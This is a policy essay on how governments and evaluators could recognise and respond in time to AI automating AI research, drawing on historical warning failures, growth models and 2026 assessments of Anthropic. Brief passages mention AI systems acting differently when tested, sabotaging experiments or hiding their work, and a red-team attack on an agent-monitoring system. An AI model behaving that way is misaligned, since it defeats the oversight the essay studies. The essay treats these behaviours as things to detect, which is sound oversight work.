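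But the doubts were partly scientific. A chain reaction in natural uranium needed far too much material for a bomb. A bomb would need uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, and nobody had enough of it for the crucial experiment. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) describes how two American reviews in 1941 disappointed Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science, because the reviewers could not promise a weapon soon.

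That July, Britain's MAUD Committee produced the report that changed his mind. It estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion, and that a bomb small enough for existing aircraft could be ready in about two years. Bush briefed Roosevelt on 9 October, and the president approved the project on 19 January 1942, more than 29 months after Einstein signed his letter.

Even this report nearly failed to get through. The Australian physicist Mark Oliphant flew to Washington to find out why the Americans had not replied, and discovered that Briggs had locked the British reports in his safe without showing them to his committee (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The S-1 Committee*, 2017). But Bush had received a draft through his London office.

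The British report succeeded where Szilard had failed because it came from a trusted group and specified an amount of material, a method and a date. The date was wrong. The first American review was more accurate, as it had said there would be no bomb before 1945, and the first test took place in July 1945. Bush acted on the British forecast because it was more specific and more hopeful.

### What the silence gave away

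By 1940 American physicists had agreed to the secrecy that Szilard wanted. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, noticed that articles on uranium had disappeared from foreign journals. *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* describes how he concluded from their absence that other countries were secretly building a bomb, and wrote to leading scientists and to Stalin.

Flyorov correctly inferred from missing articles that secret work on a bomb was under way. Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) credits his letter with starting the Soviet bomb programme, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* notes that Stalin may never have seen it. Soviet spies with access to the secrets had also been reporting on British and American work since 1941, but Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money,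 according to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*. The Wilson Center attributes the small programme that Stalin began around the end of 1942 to pressure from scientists as well as the spies' reports.

### Acting before the science was settled

On 16 May 1985, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their Halley station in early spring had fallen by almost half in ten years (summarised in EBSCO's *Researchers Discover a Hole in the Ozone Layer*). According to MercoPress (2025), the finding immediately raised worldwide concern about human health. In September 1987, 28 months after the report, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol to cut the gases responsible.

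NASA's satellites had been measuring ozone since the late 1970s. According to RealClimate (2017), NASA's scientists noticed strangely low readings in 1984, but were still checking them because a station at the South Pole was wrongly reporting normal levels. The article describes the usual account, in which NASA threw out the low readings as bad data and found the ozone hole only when it went back to them, as mostly but not entirely true. The scientists' caution was reasonable, and the case shows how one faulty instrument can delay recognition even when another is working.

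Governments could move quickly in 1987 because they had started long before. Chemists had given their warning in 1974, and countries had signed a framework treaty two months before the British paper appeared. Negotiators then agreed to halve production of the main gases before scientists had established what caused the hole, and tightened the limits as the evidence improved. A few companies made most of these gases, and they could develop substitutes. Even so, UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* projects full recovery only after 2070, because the gases stay in the air for 50 years or more.

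### Was the problem data, interpretation or will?

The dates below are approximate where leaders came round gradually.

| Case | Good evidence available | Leaders accepted it | Major action | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, United States | March 1939 | October 1941 | January 1942 | Scientific doubt and reluctance to spend |
| Pearl Harbor | Autumn 1941, in scattered pieces | 7 December 1941 | Next day | Interpretation |
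| Soviet bomb test | 3 September 1949 | By 23 September 1949 | 1950 | Slow response |
| Missiles in Cuba | 14 October 1962 | 16 October 1962 | 22 October 1962 | Missing photographs |
| Yom Kippur War | Days before the attack | Early on 6 October 1973 | Same morning | Interpretation |
| Ozone hole | May 1985 | Late 1985 | September 1987 | Checking data, then negotiation |
| COVID-19, Britain | Late January 2020 | Mid-March 2020 | 23 March 2020 | Interpretation and willingness to act |

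Missing data was the main obstacle only in Cuba, though better data would also have helped with fission. Betts similarly argued that military surprises result mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them, and only secondarily from analysts failing to find the relevant facts.

Betts also thought that reorganising intelligence agencies could not prevent such failures, because each remedy creates new problems. A government that always plans for the worst case, for instance, will raise many false alarms. If it appoints a devil's advocate to challenge every estimate, leaders may come to treat the objections as a formality.

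This view seems too pessimistic about the value of collecting better evidence. The official estimates were wrong in 1949 and 1962, but leaders abandoned them within weeks of detecting fallout in 1949 and within days of seeing photographs in 1962. The obstacle in both cases was a mistaken expectation, which the new data corrected because it left so little room for interpretation.

### Why famous cases can mislead

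Nobody can tell from seven famous cases how often governments recognise danger in time, because historians mostly study disasters and dramatic escapes. Grabo notes in *Warning Intelligence* that a successful warning often goes unnoticed because "a non-event attracts no attention". According to the introduction to an interview with Betts on War Room, the US Army War College's site, successes far outnumber failures.

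A successful warning can look like a mistake. If an attacker calls off an invasion because the defender has mobilised, the prediction of war turns out to be false. Similarly, if AI companies slowed down after a warning and no disaster followed, critics could say the danger had never existed.

People forget most false alarms unless they were expensive. In 1976, after an outbreak at an army base, the US government feared a deadly flu pandemic that never came. The government vaccinated about 45 million people within a few months, then stopped after doctors linked the vaccine to a rare form of paralysis. AI has also had false alarms, such as the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years.

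Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who denied every prediction of war between 1903 and 1950 and boasted of being wrong only twice. His two errors were the world wars, so his record was excellent only if every year counted equally.

Hindsight makes the signs look clearer than they were. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how a historical event had turned out thought the outcome had been more predictable than people who didn't know did. Szilard is an attractive example for people worried about AI. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, retells his exchange with Fermi. But people remember Szilard because he was right, and a sceptic could just as easily cite the 1976 vaccination campaign as a false alarm.

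### How AI differs

A crunch period should be easier to recognise than most of these surprises in some respects. Many people already expect one. AI companies have written policies about it, and their chief scientists have publicly warned of it. AI companies also often want to advertise their progress, whereas Egypt and Japan hid their plans. The change would probably last for months, so evaluators could repeat their measurements, which an observer at Pearl Harbor could not do.

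However, people can expect a crunch period without knowing what it will look like. Fallout from a bomb is very hard to mistake for anything else, but a faster rise in AI scores has several possible explanations. Nobody has lived through an earlier crunch period, whereas South Korea had already lived through MERS. AI systems, unlike fallout, may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

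Access is the biggest difference from 1949. American planes could collect evidence over the Pacific without Soviet consent, but METR needed Anthropic's permission to study its research and publish the findings. Without such access, outsiders may have to infer secret work from missing publications, as Flyorov did. If several AI companies suddenly stopped publishing work on automated research, that would be a reason to investigate, but it would be weaker evidence than the missing uranium papers because companies also withhold research to protect products from their rivals.

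## If the change is recognised, is there time to act?

Recognising a crunch period would help only if enough time remained to act. In 1973 Israel's leaders accepted that war was coming about ten hours before it began, which was too late to call up all the reserves.

Economists know this problem from recessions. In 1948 Milton Friedman divided a government's delay into the time it takes to recognise the need for action, the time it takes to decide, and the time before the decision has an effect. The committee that dates American recessions didn't announce until December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. Congress acted sooner, passing tax rebates in February 2008, but the first payments didn't go out until late April.

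For the crunch period, the condition for acting in time is:

recognition lag + decision time + time to take effect < time left to steer

The time needed to act and the time left to steer both begin at the start of the crunch period. The time left to steer ends when people can no longer change the outcome. A measure that slows AI research also extends that time, so a quick but modest measure can give a slower, stronger one time to take effect.

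### How fast progress could speed up

Nobody knows how long people would have to steer, but researchers have estimated how quickly AI progress could accelerate. The answer depends heavily on r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is the number of times AI software doubles in quality when research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, better software also means more or better researchers, so the value of r decides whether the loop sustains itself:

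- If r is below 1, progress fades. With an r of 0.5, doubling the AI workforce improves the software by about 41%. The workforce then grows by 41%, which improves the software by only 19%, and so on.
- If r is exactly 1, each doubling of the workforce doubles the software, and progress continues at a steady rate.
- If r is above 1, each doubling leads to more than one further doubling, and progress keeps accelerating for as long as r stays above 1.

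Chan and colleagues took their estimates of r, between 1.2 and 1.9, from a study of three subfields of AI research. Their formula for the growth rate of software quality, A, is:

growth rate = c × A^(λ − β)

Here λ measures how much extra research labour helps, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, c is a constant, and r is λ divided by β. Across the three subfields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, so every doubling of A makes progress about 1.31 times as fast, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress is then more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

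Most of the acceleration comes late. On these figures, progress reaches p times its starting pace after about 19 × (1 − 1/p) months:

| Pace compared with the start | Months after full automation |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 9.5 |
| 5 times | 15 |
| 10 times | 17 |

An evaluator who noticed the change only when the pace had doubled would have about seven and a half months before it reached ten times the original. If the evaluator then spent 12 weeks confirming the change, the pace would by then be about 2.8 times the original.

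The calculation starts when AI does all the research. Anthropic's staff still do essential parts of the research there, so METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled does not put the company at month 9.5. The calculation also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any speed-up that AI causes before it does all the research.

The value of r is very uncertain. For two of the three subfields, the 90% range includes values below 1, and one range runs from 0.38 to 2.71. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, and including them would raise r. In 2025 Transformer reported an earlier estimate, based on interviews with AI researchers, that automation could speed up progress by anywhere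 from two to 20 times.

### What could slow it down

A shortage of computing power could prevent the acceleration. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow this way. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at full scale, but researchers can already predict some full-scale results from very small ones.

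Tasks that are hard for AI could also hold up overall progress. One theoretical study found that fast enough automation could overcome this, but researchers lack data on which tasks will stay hard. A company could avoid some of the wait for long training runs by repeatedly improving a model it has already trained, or by finding methods that need less training.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows why this waiting time matters. Formulas like the one above treat improvement as continuous. If r stays above 1, they predict infinitely capable software at a definite date, about month 19 on Chan and colleagues' figures. In practice, a company has to finish one AI system before that system can help build the next. Ord calls the time between one system and the next the "generation time". As long as it cannot fall below some minimum, only a limited number of improvements fit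 into any period, so progress can't become infinite however large each improvement is.

Ord illustrates the runaway case with a 1985 model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. In the model, AIs that do research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. After four years, computers are infinitely fast. If no doubling could take less than three months, however, computers would be only 32 times as fast after four years, and their speed would then grow 16-fold a year.

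Ord told Wiblin in July 2026 that AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but he doesn't think this makes self-improvement safe. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed there, each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress. A government that needs 18 months to respond would be too late with or without an explosion.

Ord also shows that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from measurements over a limited period without assuming the shape of the whole curve. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third fits both an explosion and a curve that never becomes vertical. Near the borderline between the two, small differences lead to very different futures, and measurements of AI ability are too rough to detect them. An official who waits for proof of an explosion before acting will therefore probably not get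 it in time.

### What a 12-week assessment costs

METR began its work at Anthropic on 12 August 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November, about 12 weeks later. How much progress a company makes in that time depends on its pace. The table's last column is based on the illustrative assumption that people could still steer for another three years' worth of progress at the old pace.

| Pace | Progress during a 12-week assessment, in time at the old pace | Time left to steer |
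|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 12 weeks | 3 years |
| 2 times | 24 weeks | 18 months |
| 5 times | 60 weeks | about 7 months |
| 10 times | 120 weeks, or 2.3 years | less than 4 months |

At twice the old pace, the assessment takes up about 15% of the time left. At ten times the old pace, it takes up more than three quarters of the time left before anyone has decided what to do.

The full recognition lag was longer than 12 weeks. METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by mid-July, almost four months before the company declared that it had.

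Later assessments could be faster if evaluators are already inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. But the company can still narrow what evaluators examine. Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making AI more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. Cotra's plan relies on companies moving AI labour into safety work, and the check could have shown outsiders whether Anthropic had started to do so.

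### How quickly people responded in 2026

The US government's fastest response took effect within hours. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday it received an order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic said it could be sure of complying only by disabling both models for every customer. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported the shutdown shortly after midnight. Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* described the order as the US government's most significant step yet to restrict access to the most advanced AI. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a Commerce Department review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts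 Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

Anthropic also acted fairly quickly in November. Twenty days after it declared its threshold met, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, though he said no incident had prompted the delay. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, probably partly because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its rivals have not stopped training.

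Legislatures and international bodies work on a much longer timescale. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) described three major proposals in the US Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. On 23 November, Al Jazeera reported, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks.

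According to The National Law Review, the European Union amended its AI Act to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, and that ban took effect in just over four months.

| Response | Time needed | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | 3 days from the model's release to the order, then hours | Access to two models, for 18 days |
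| Anthropic's training delay | 20 days from declaring its threshold met | The next model's training, for at least six weeks |
| EU ban on fake-nude apps | Just over 4 months from the amendment taking force | One kind of app |
| UN framework | A goal of one year | Countries that agree to it |
| SAFE AI Act, if passed | 18 months for most measures | Frontier developers in the US |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | 40 to 48 months from the original law taking force | Many uses of AI in business and government |

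The fast responses needed few people to agree. In June, the Commerce Department used its existing national security export controls, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. It sent one order to one company, which could comply by switching off access. Officials also had a specific reason to act, because Amazon's tip-off about the jailbreak had reportedly made the White House worry about Chinese access to Mythos 5 (RANE, 2026). Anthropic could delay its own training run without persuading a rival or a parliament. Most of the slow measures require new institutions, or agreement among people who want different things.

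The fast responses also did little to slow AI research. By Anthropic's account, the June order did not stop American employees from using the models to build better ones, which is the research that would matter in a crunch period. The SAFE AI Act could cover that research. But even if Congress passed the act on the day AI took over all AI research, most of its measures would not start until month 18. On Chan and colleagues' figures, the pace of research would reach ten times its starting value in month 17.

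Chan and colleagues conclude that governments have to prepare measures in advance and activate them as the evidence comes in. They suggest that officials work out with AI companies and data centre operators how to pause particular AI research workloads. A pause on research could then work much like the June order, with a legal power in place, a known recipient and a tested way to comply. They also recommend emergency plans, crisis simulations and tools for checking whether other countries are keeping to an agreement. Governments can make all these preparations without knowing when the crunch period will start.

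### The cost of acting too early

The June order also shows what can go wrong when a government acts fast. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic’s Models Are Offline* (2026) quoted an open letter from dozens of security specialists. They argued that other models, including Chinese ones, could do the same things and that the order had taken the best tools away from people defending computer systems. If they were right, defenders lost those tools for 18 days for very little benefit.

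Techdirt also argued that the real motive was political, because the White House saw an expert whom Anthropic had consulted as a "radical Democrat". The passages it quoted support the weaker claim that the choice of expert made an existing dispute worse. But a power that officials can use within hours and without giving detailed reasons is easy to abuse. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed controls could let a government slow down every company except a favourite. Slowing AI research would also delay its benefits, such as new medical treatments.

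The 18 days also support acting early, because the government could reverse its decision but nobody could recover the time lost by acting too late. Waiting for better evidence becomes riskier as progress speeds up. If progress were ten times as fast as before, a two-week pause while evaluators checked a company's records would hold back about 20 weeks of progress at the old pace. If the records showed nothing unusual, the company would have lost two weeks.

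Repeated false alarms would damage a government's credibility, so when the evidence is weak, the government should prefer short measures with a fixed end date and a published reason. This would not satisfy people who think only a long halt would be safe, but a short pause could give them time to make their case.

### Could AI speed up institutions as well?

Officials could use AI to analyse company data, draft rules and compare options. Chan and colleagues recommend finding safe ways to do this, and note that AI could speed up safety research too. If AI sped up governments as much as it sped up AI research, the lags would matter much less.

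However, governments spend much of their response time on steps that AI cannot do for them. Suppose a new rule takes 18 months, with six for analysis and drafting and 12 for consultation, votes and hiring inspectors. If AI made the analysis and drafting ten times as fast, the rule would still take 12.6 months. A government could shorten the rest by consulting fewer people or skipping a vote, but those steps exist partly to prevent mistakes and abuses of power.

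METR's assessment is a small example of this. METR used Anthropic's models mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny, but its staff still had to interview people, and the work took eleven weeks.

The benefit would also vary by field. In computer security, attackers and defenders can both work at the speed of AI, although an organisation may still take weeks to install a fix. In biology, AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine against it, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient.

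Governments would also have to trust the AI they relied on. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has yet found a reliable way to use AI to oversee other AI, and that recent systems have become harder to oversee. The companies a government would be trying to regulate own the most capable systems, so the government might need a developer's own AI to judge whether that developer should slow down.

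## What would make the onset easier to recognise?

A government would depend less on a developer's word if it decided in advance which figures the developer must report, who may check them and what happens when they change. METR's *AI Action Plan comment* advised the US government in March 2025 to measure how far the leading American developers had automated their research. Twenty months later, the best measurement was METR's own, which covered one company and required its permission.

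### Standard figures

In March 2026 Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for the automation of AI research. They range from tests of AI on research tasks to records of how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments or hide what they did. If every developer reported them, outsiders would no longer have to rely on whatever each company chose to count.

One of the most informative measures is how researchers spend their time. Software would sort what appears on their screens into categories, such as writing code, designing experiments and checking AI's work. Suppose a typical researcher spends 60% of her week doing research herself and 10% directing and checking AI. If the figures are 20% and 50% a year later, AI has probably taken over much of the work. Unlike a staff survey, this measure doesn't depend on people judging their own speed, which the programmers in METR's trial did badly.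 But it misses any thinking researchers do away from the screen, and many would object to software that watches them.

Another metric covers high-stakes decisions, such as launching a big training run or dividing computing power among teams. Each time managers made one, a short survey would record what AI had contributed. AI might have drafted a memo, supplied the options, or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. Choosing what to work on may be among the last tasks that AI takes over, so this survey could reveal a change that counting code would miss. The answers would be subjective, though, and researchers might play down AI's role to protect their reputations.

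Chan and colleagues rated each metric for how practical it is to collect and how sensitive the results would be.

| Metric | Possible sign of automation | Practicality | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | More time directing and checking AI | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | AI shapes more of the major choices | Low to moderate | High |
| Division of computing power | A shift towards AI used inside the company | Moderate to high | High |
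| Computing's share of research spending | A rising share | High | Moderate |
| Staff views on AI's usefulness | Higher estimates of uplift | High | Low |

The two computing metrics would take little extra work to collect, because companies already plan their chip use months ahead and track research spending for tax purposes. Companies could publish the staff surveys and perhaps broad figures on researchers' time. For the other three, Chan and colleagues want governments to set up confidential reporting, possibly with only industry-wide totals.

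Anthropic and OpenAI already publish figures they choose themselves, mostly on code, completed tasks, agents' working time and staff opinion. Google has been vaguer, stating that its staff use AI in almost all coding, technical design and research ideation, "to different degrees depending on the task" (quoted in Chan and colleagues' September paper).

Confidential reporting would address much of the objection that reports would help competitors. Officials would still need each company's own figure, even if they published only the total, because an industry-wide total could hide the change they are looking for. For example, if five equally large companies each use 10% of their chips for their own AI researchers, and one raises its share to 35%, the industry's share rises only to 15%.

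Companies could also manipulate the figures. A developer afraid of regulation might relabel an AI research job as product testing. Chan and colleagues suggest common definitions and outside organisations to collect or corroborate the data. Using several metrics also helps. A company hiding automation would then have to falsify its time records, chip logs and accounts, and more employees would notice.

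In a June 2025 post on what companies should share, METR acknowledged that disclosure rules might discourage developers from looking for risks, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. It proposed sharing some information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. That protects secrets, but companies can only share what they have measured, so a rule would have to require measurement as well as disclosure.

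None of the proposals deals well with delay. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics measure automation that has already happened, while tests of AI on research tasks give earlier but less precise warning. More frequent reports would help a little. If companies reported every quarter and took a month to prepare the figures, officials might not see a change until four months after it happened. Monthly reports prepared in a week would cut that to about five weeks. Neither schedule would help much if automating one last task sped up research but barely changed any of the metrics.

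### Evaluators, auditors and inspectors

Somebody has to check the figures, and the terms of access affect how far readers can trust the findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but when a company can block reviews it dislikes, readers should trust the favourable ones less, because they can't tell how many others it blocked. METR's assessment of acceleration, published 16 days later, had better terms because METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence.

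Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but the two have a partnership to help Accenture's clients use Claude, so Accenture has some reason to stay on good terms.

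METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues for assessing a whole company periodically, because the usual practice of assessing one model at its release misses much of what happens inside the company. This would not need many staff. METR's work at Anthropic took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or roughly 28 person-weeks. At that rate, four assessments a year at each of five companies would take about 550 person-weeks, or a year's work for 12 people. Finding 12 people with the right skills, whom both the companies and the public trust, would be harder than paying them, since METR alone raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*.

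Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want to build a whole profession of AI auditors. They define four levels of assurance:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice, with limited access.
- **Level 2** gives auditors more private information and covers the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company.

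For now, audits could catch honest mistakes and some concealment, but a determined company might still fool the auditors. Audit findings also go out of date quickly, so Brundage and colleagues want each one to lapse when the facts behind it change. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) identified the supply of qualified auditors as another difficulty.

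Auditors may also be lenient with a company that pays them. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal, and Congress then created a board to oversee the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, along with waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also suggest that governments make audits a condition of some purchases, to draw in reluctant companies.

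Government inspectors could enter AI companies without an invitation. Chan and colleagues' September paper suggests putting independent examiners inside some AI companies and cites the American regulators of nuclear plants and banks as models. The nuclear regulator has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and it normally moves them after seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal from November, would also put examiners inside the companies. It would give federal agencies six months to publish a scale of AI hazards and the safeguards required at each level.

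An inspector can recognise a problem without anyone fixing it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. AI inspectors might also look for the wrong thing. The November framework's hazard scale covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not the pace of research. Brundage and colleagues' four categories of risk also leave it out. An inspector following such a list could approve every safeguard at a company whose research had doubled in speed, so the list should include the pace of research.

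All these arrangements give more people access to secrets. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to public AI models from it in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six confidentiality levels, the strictest of which limits information to a small group. Brundage and colleagues would let a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises. These precautions reduce the risk of leaks, but an evaluator that works with several rival developers will remain an attractive target.

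### Evidence that others can check

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks talk of auditing is premature. Auditors verify claims against a standard, but companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify, and no settled standard exists. She would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Rival companies could then copy safety methods that work, scientists without a stake in the industry could join the debate, and everyone could judge how good the evaluators were.

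Cotra's objection is weaker for acceleration, because an auditor can at least roughly check a claim like "our models are improving twice as fast as last year." Her case for publishing evidence still holds, since an official who reads only a conclusion can't tell whether the evaluator overlooked something. But six weeks after her essay, METR had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative about Anthropic. She accepts that evaluators have to protect intellectual property, and she has no way to make a company publish what it regards as a trade secret.

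METR has also published a proposal for telling the public more about the risk of losing control of advanced AI. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president said policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do. For the crunch period, policymakers also need facts about how AI is changing AI companies, because an AI system could make research much faster without misbehaving.

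The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, is more cautious. It says in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but can't replace it. That is fair, because evaluators visit for weeks while staff see the systems every day. But Anthropic's staff also missed an acceleration, so internal work isn't enough on its own either.

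### Could officials make sense of the reports?

A government that received these figures would need people able to interpret them. Sarma and colleagues want public funding for evaluators outside the AI companies, who would write new tests as often as every month and keep some secret so that developers could not train for them. They note that leading tests often become too easy within two years. They compare the monitoring they propose to quantitative finance, where analysts follow many imperfect signals in real time.

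Governments could also interview or survey the technical staff doing the research, as *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) suggests. This would be cheap and quick, and it could reveal a change before anyone had designed a metric for it. However, employees would need legal protection to speak freely, and officials would have to allow for people's tendency to overestimate how much AI helps them.

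Chan and colleagues' September paper recommends war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. Most such games test what leaders do once they know there is a crisis. To test recognition, the organisers could give several teams realistic company reports, some from a simulated acceleration and others from a company that was only buying more chips. They could record how long each team took to raise the alarm and how often each team was wrong. Even rough figures would be useful, because nobody can measure those error rates on real crunch periods. The figures would still depend on how well the organisers had imagined a real acceleration.

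Exercises also achieve little if nobody acts on their findings. In 2016, a British simulation of a flu pandemic, called Exercise Cygnus, found that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. The government had not finished carrying out the exercise's recommendations when COVID-19 arrived.

### Agreeing beforehand what would count

Clymer and colleagues, who include researchers at American and Chinese institutions, developed their paper from a workshop of 20 experts. They define a threshold at which AI automates most research and engineering inside a company. The company has reached it when losing its AI agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers.

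A simple calculation suggests that this threshold is less demanding than it sounds. If AI makes each person u times as productive, losing it divides the company's output by u, while losing half the staff divides output by about two. The company therefore crosses the threshold when u passes about 2. Kwa's estimate of u for Anthropic was 2.5 and the staff's own median estimate was 4, so Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold by the spring of 2026.

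Nothing happened as a result, because Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". They had recommended that by this point a developer have robust tools to detect AI agents misusing its computing power, and they warned that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. In March 2026 a METR tester spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

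Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering long timelines once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. The closest figure Anthropic has published is the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision. That share was 26% in August 2026 and had been rising by about five percentage points a month. At that rate it would pass 50% in January 2027. But reaching this threshold would only require planners to revise their assumptions.

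A stronger agreement would specify the threshold, who checks whether it has been reached, how sure they must be and what happens if it has. For example, a law could require an outside assessment within three weeks of AI completing half of a company's research work. If the assessor thought it more likely than not that AI had made progress at least 1.5 times as fast, the company could not give automated research any more chips for 30 days. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about 2 times as fast, mostly because of AI, which would probably have met the second condition. Specifying the required confidence matters because Anthropic's own policy did not, and the evidence in that case was close to the threshold.

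False alarms are a serious objection to any such trigger, and the proposers say little about them. Sarma and colleagues argue that plans for difficult scenarios often prove useful in easier ones, which justifies preparing but doesn't protect the credibility of whoever raises the alarm. A better reply is to check alerts before telling the public, as officials did with the American system for detecting nuclear tests, whose first 111 alerts were false. A company could likewise report a suspicious figure in confidence and face an assessment before any announcement. This secrecy delays the common knowledge that burdensome measures need, so the law should also set a date for publishing the result.

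The power to stop or limit research is even harder to design. Clymer and colleagues think governments may need new legal powers to intervene quickly when safety clearly requires it, but they don't specify who would decide that. Chan and colleagues warn in their September paper that governments could abuse such powers, and they leave the safeguards for others to work out. A published trigger that applied equally to every company would make favouritism harder, as would the right to a quick court appeal. An expiry date offers less protection than it seems to. Under American law a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have kept renewing the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979.
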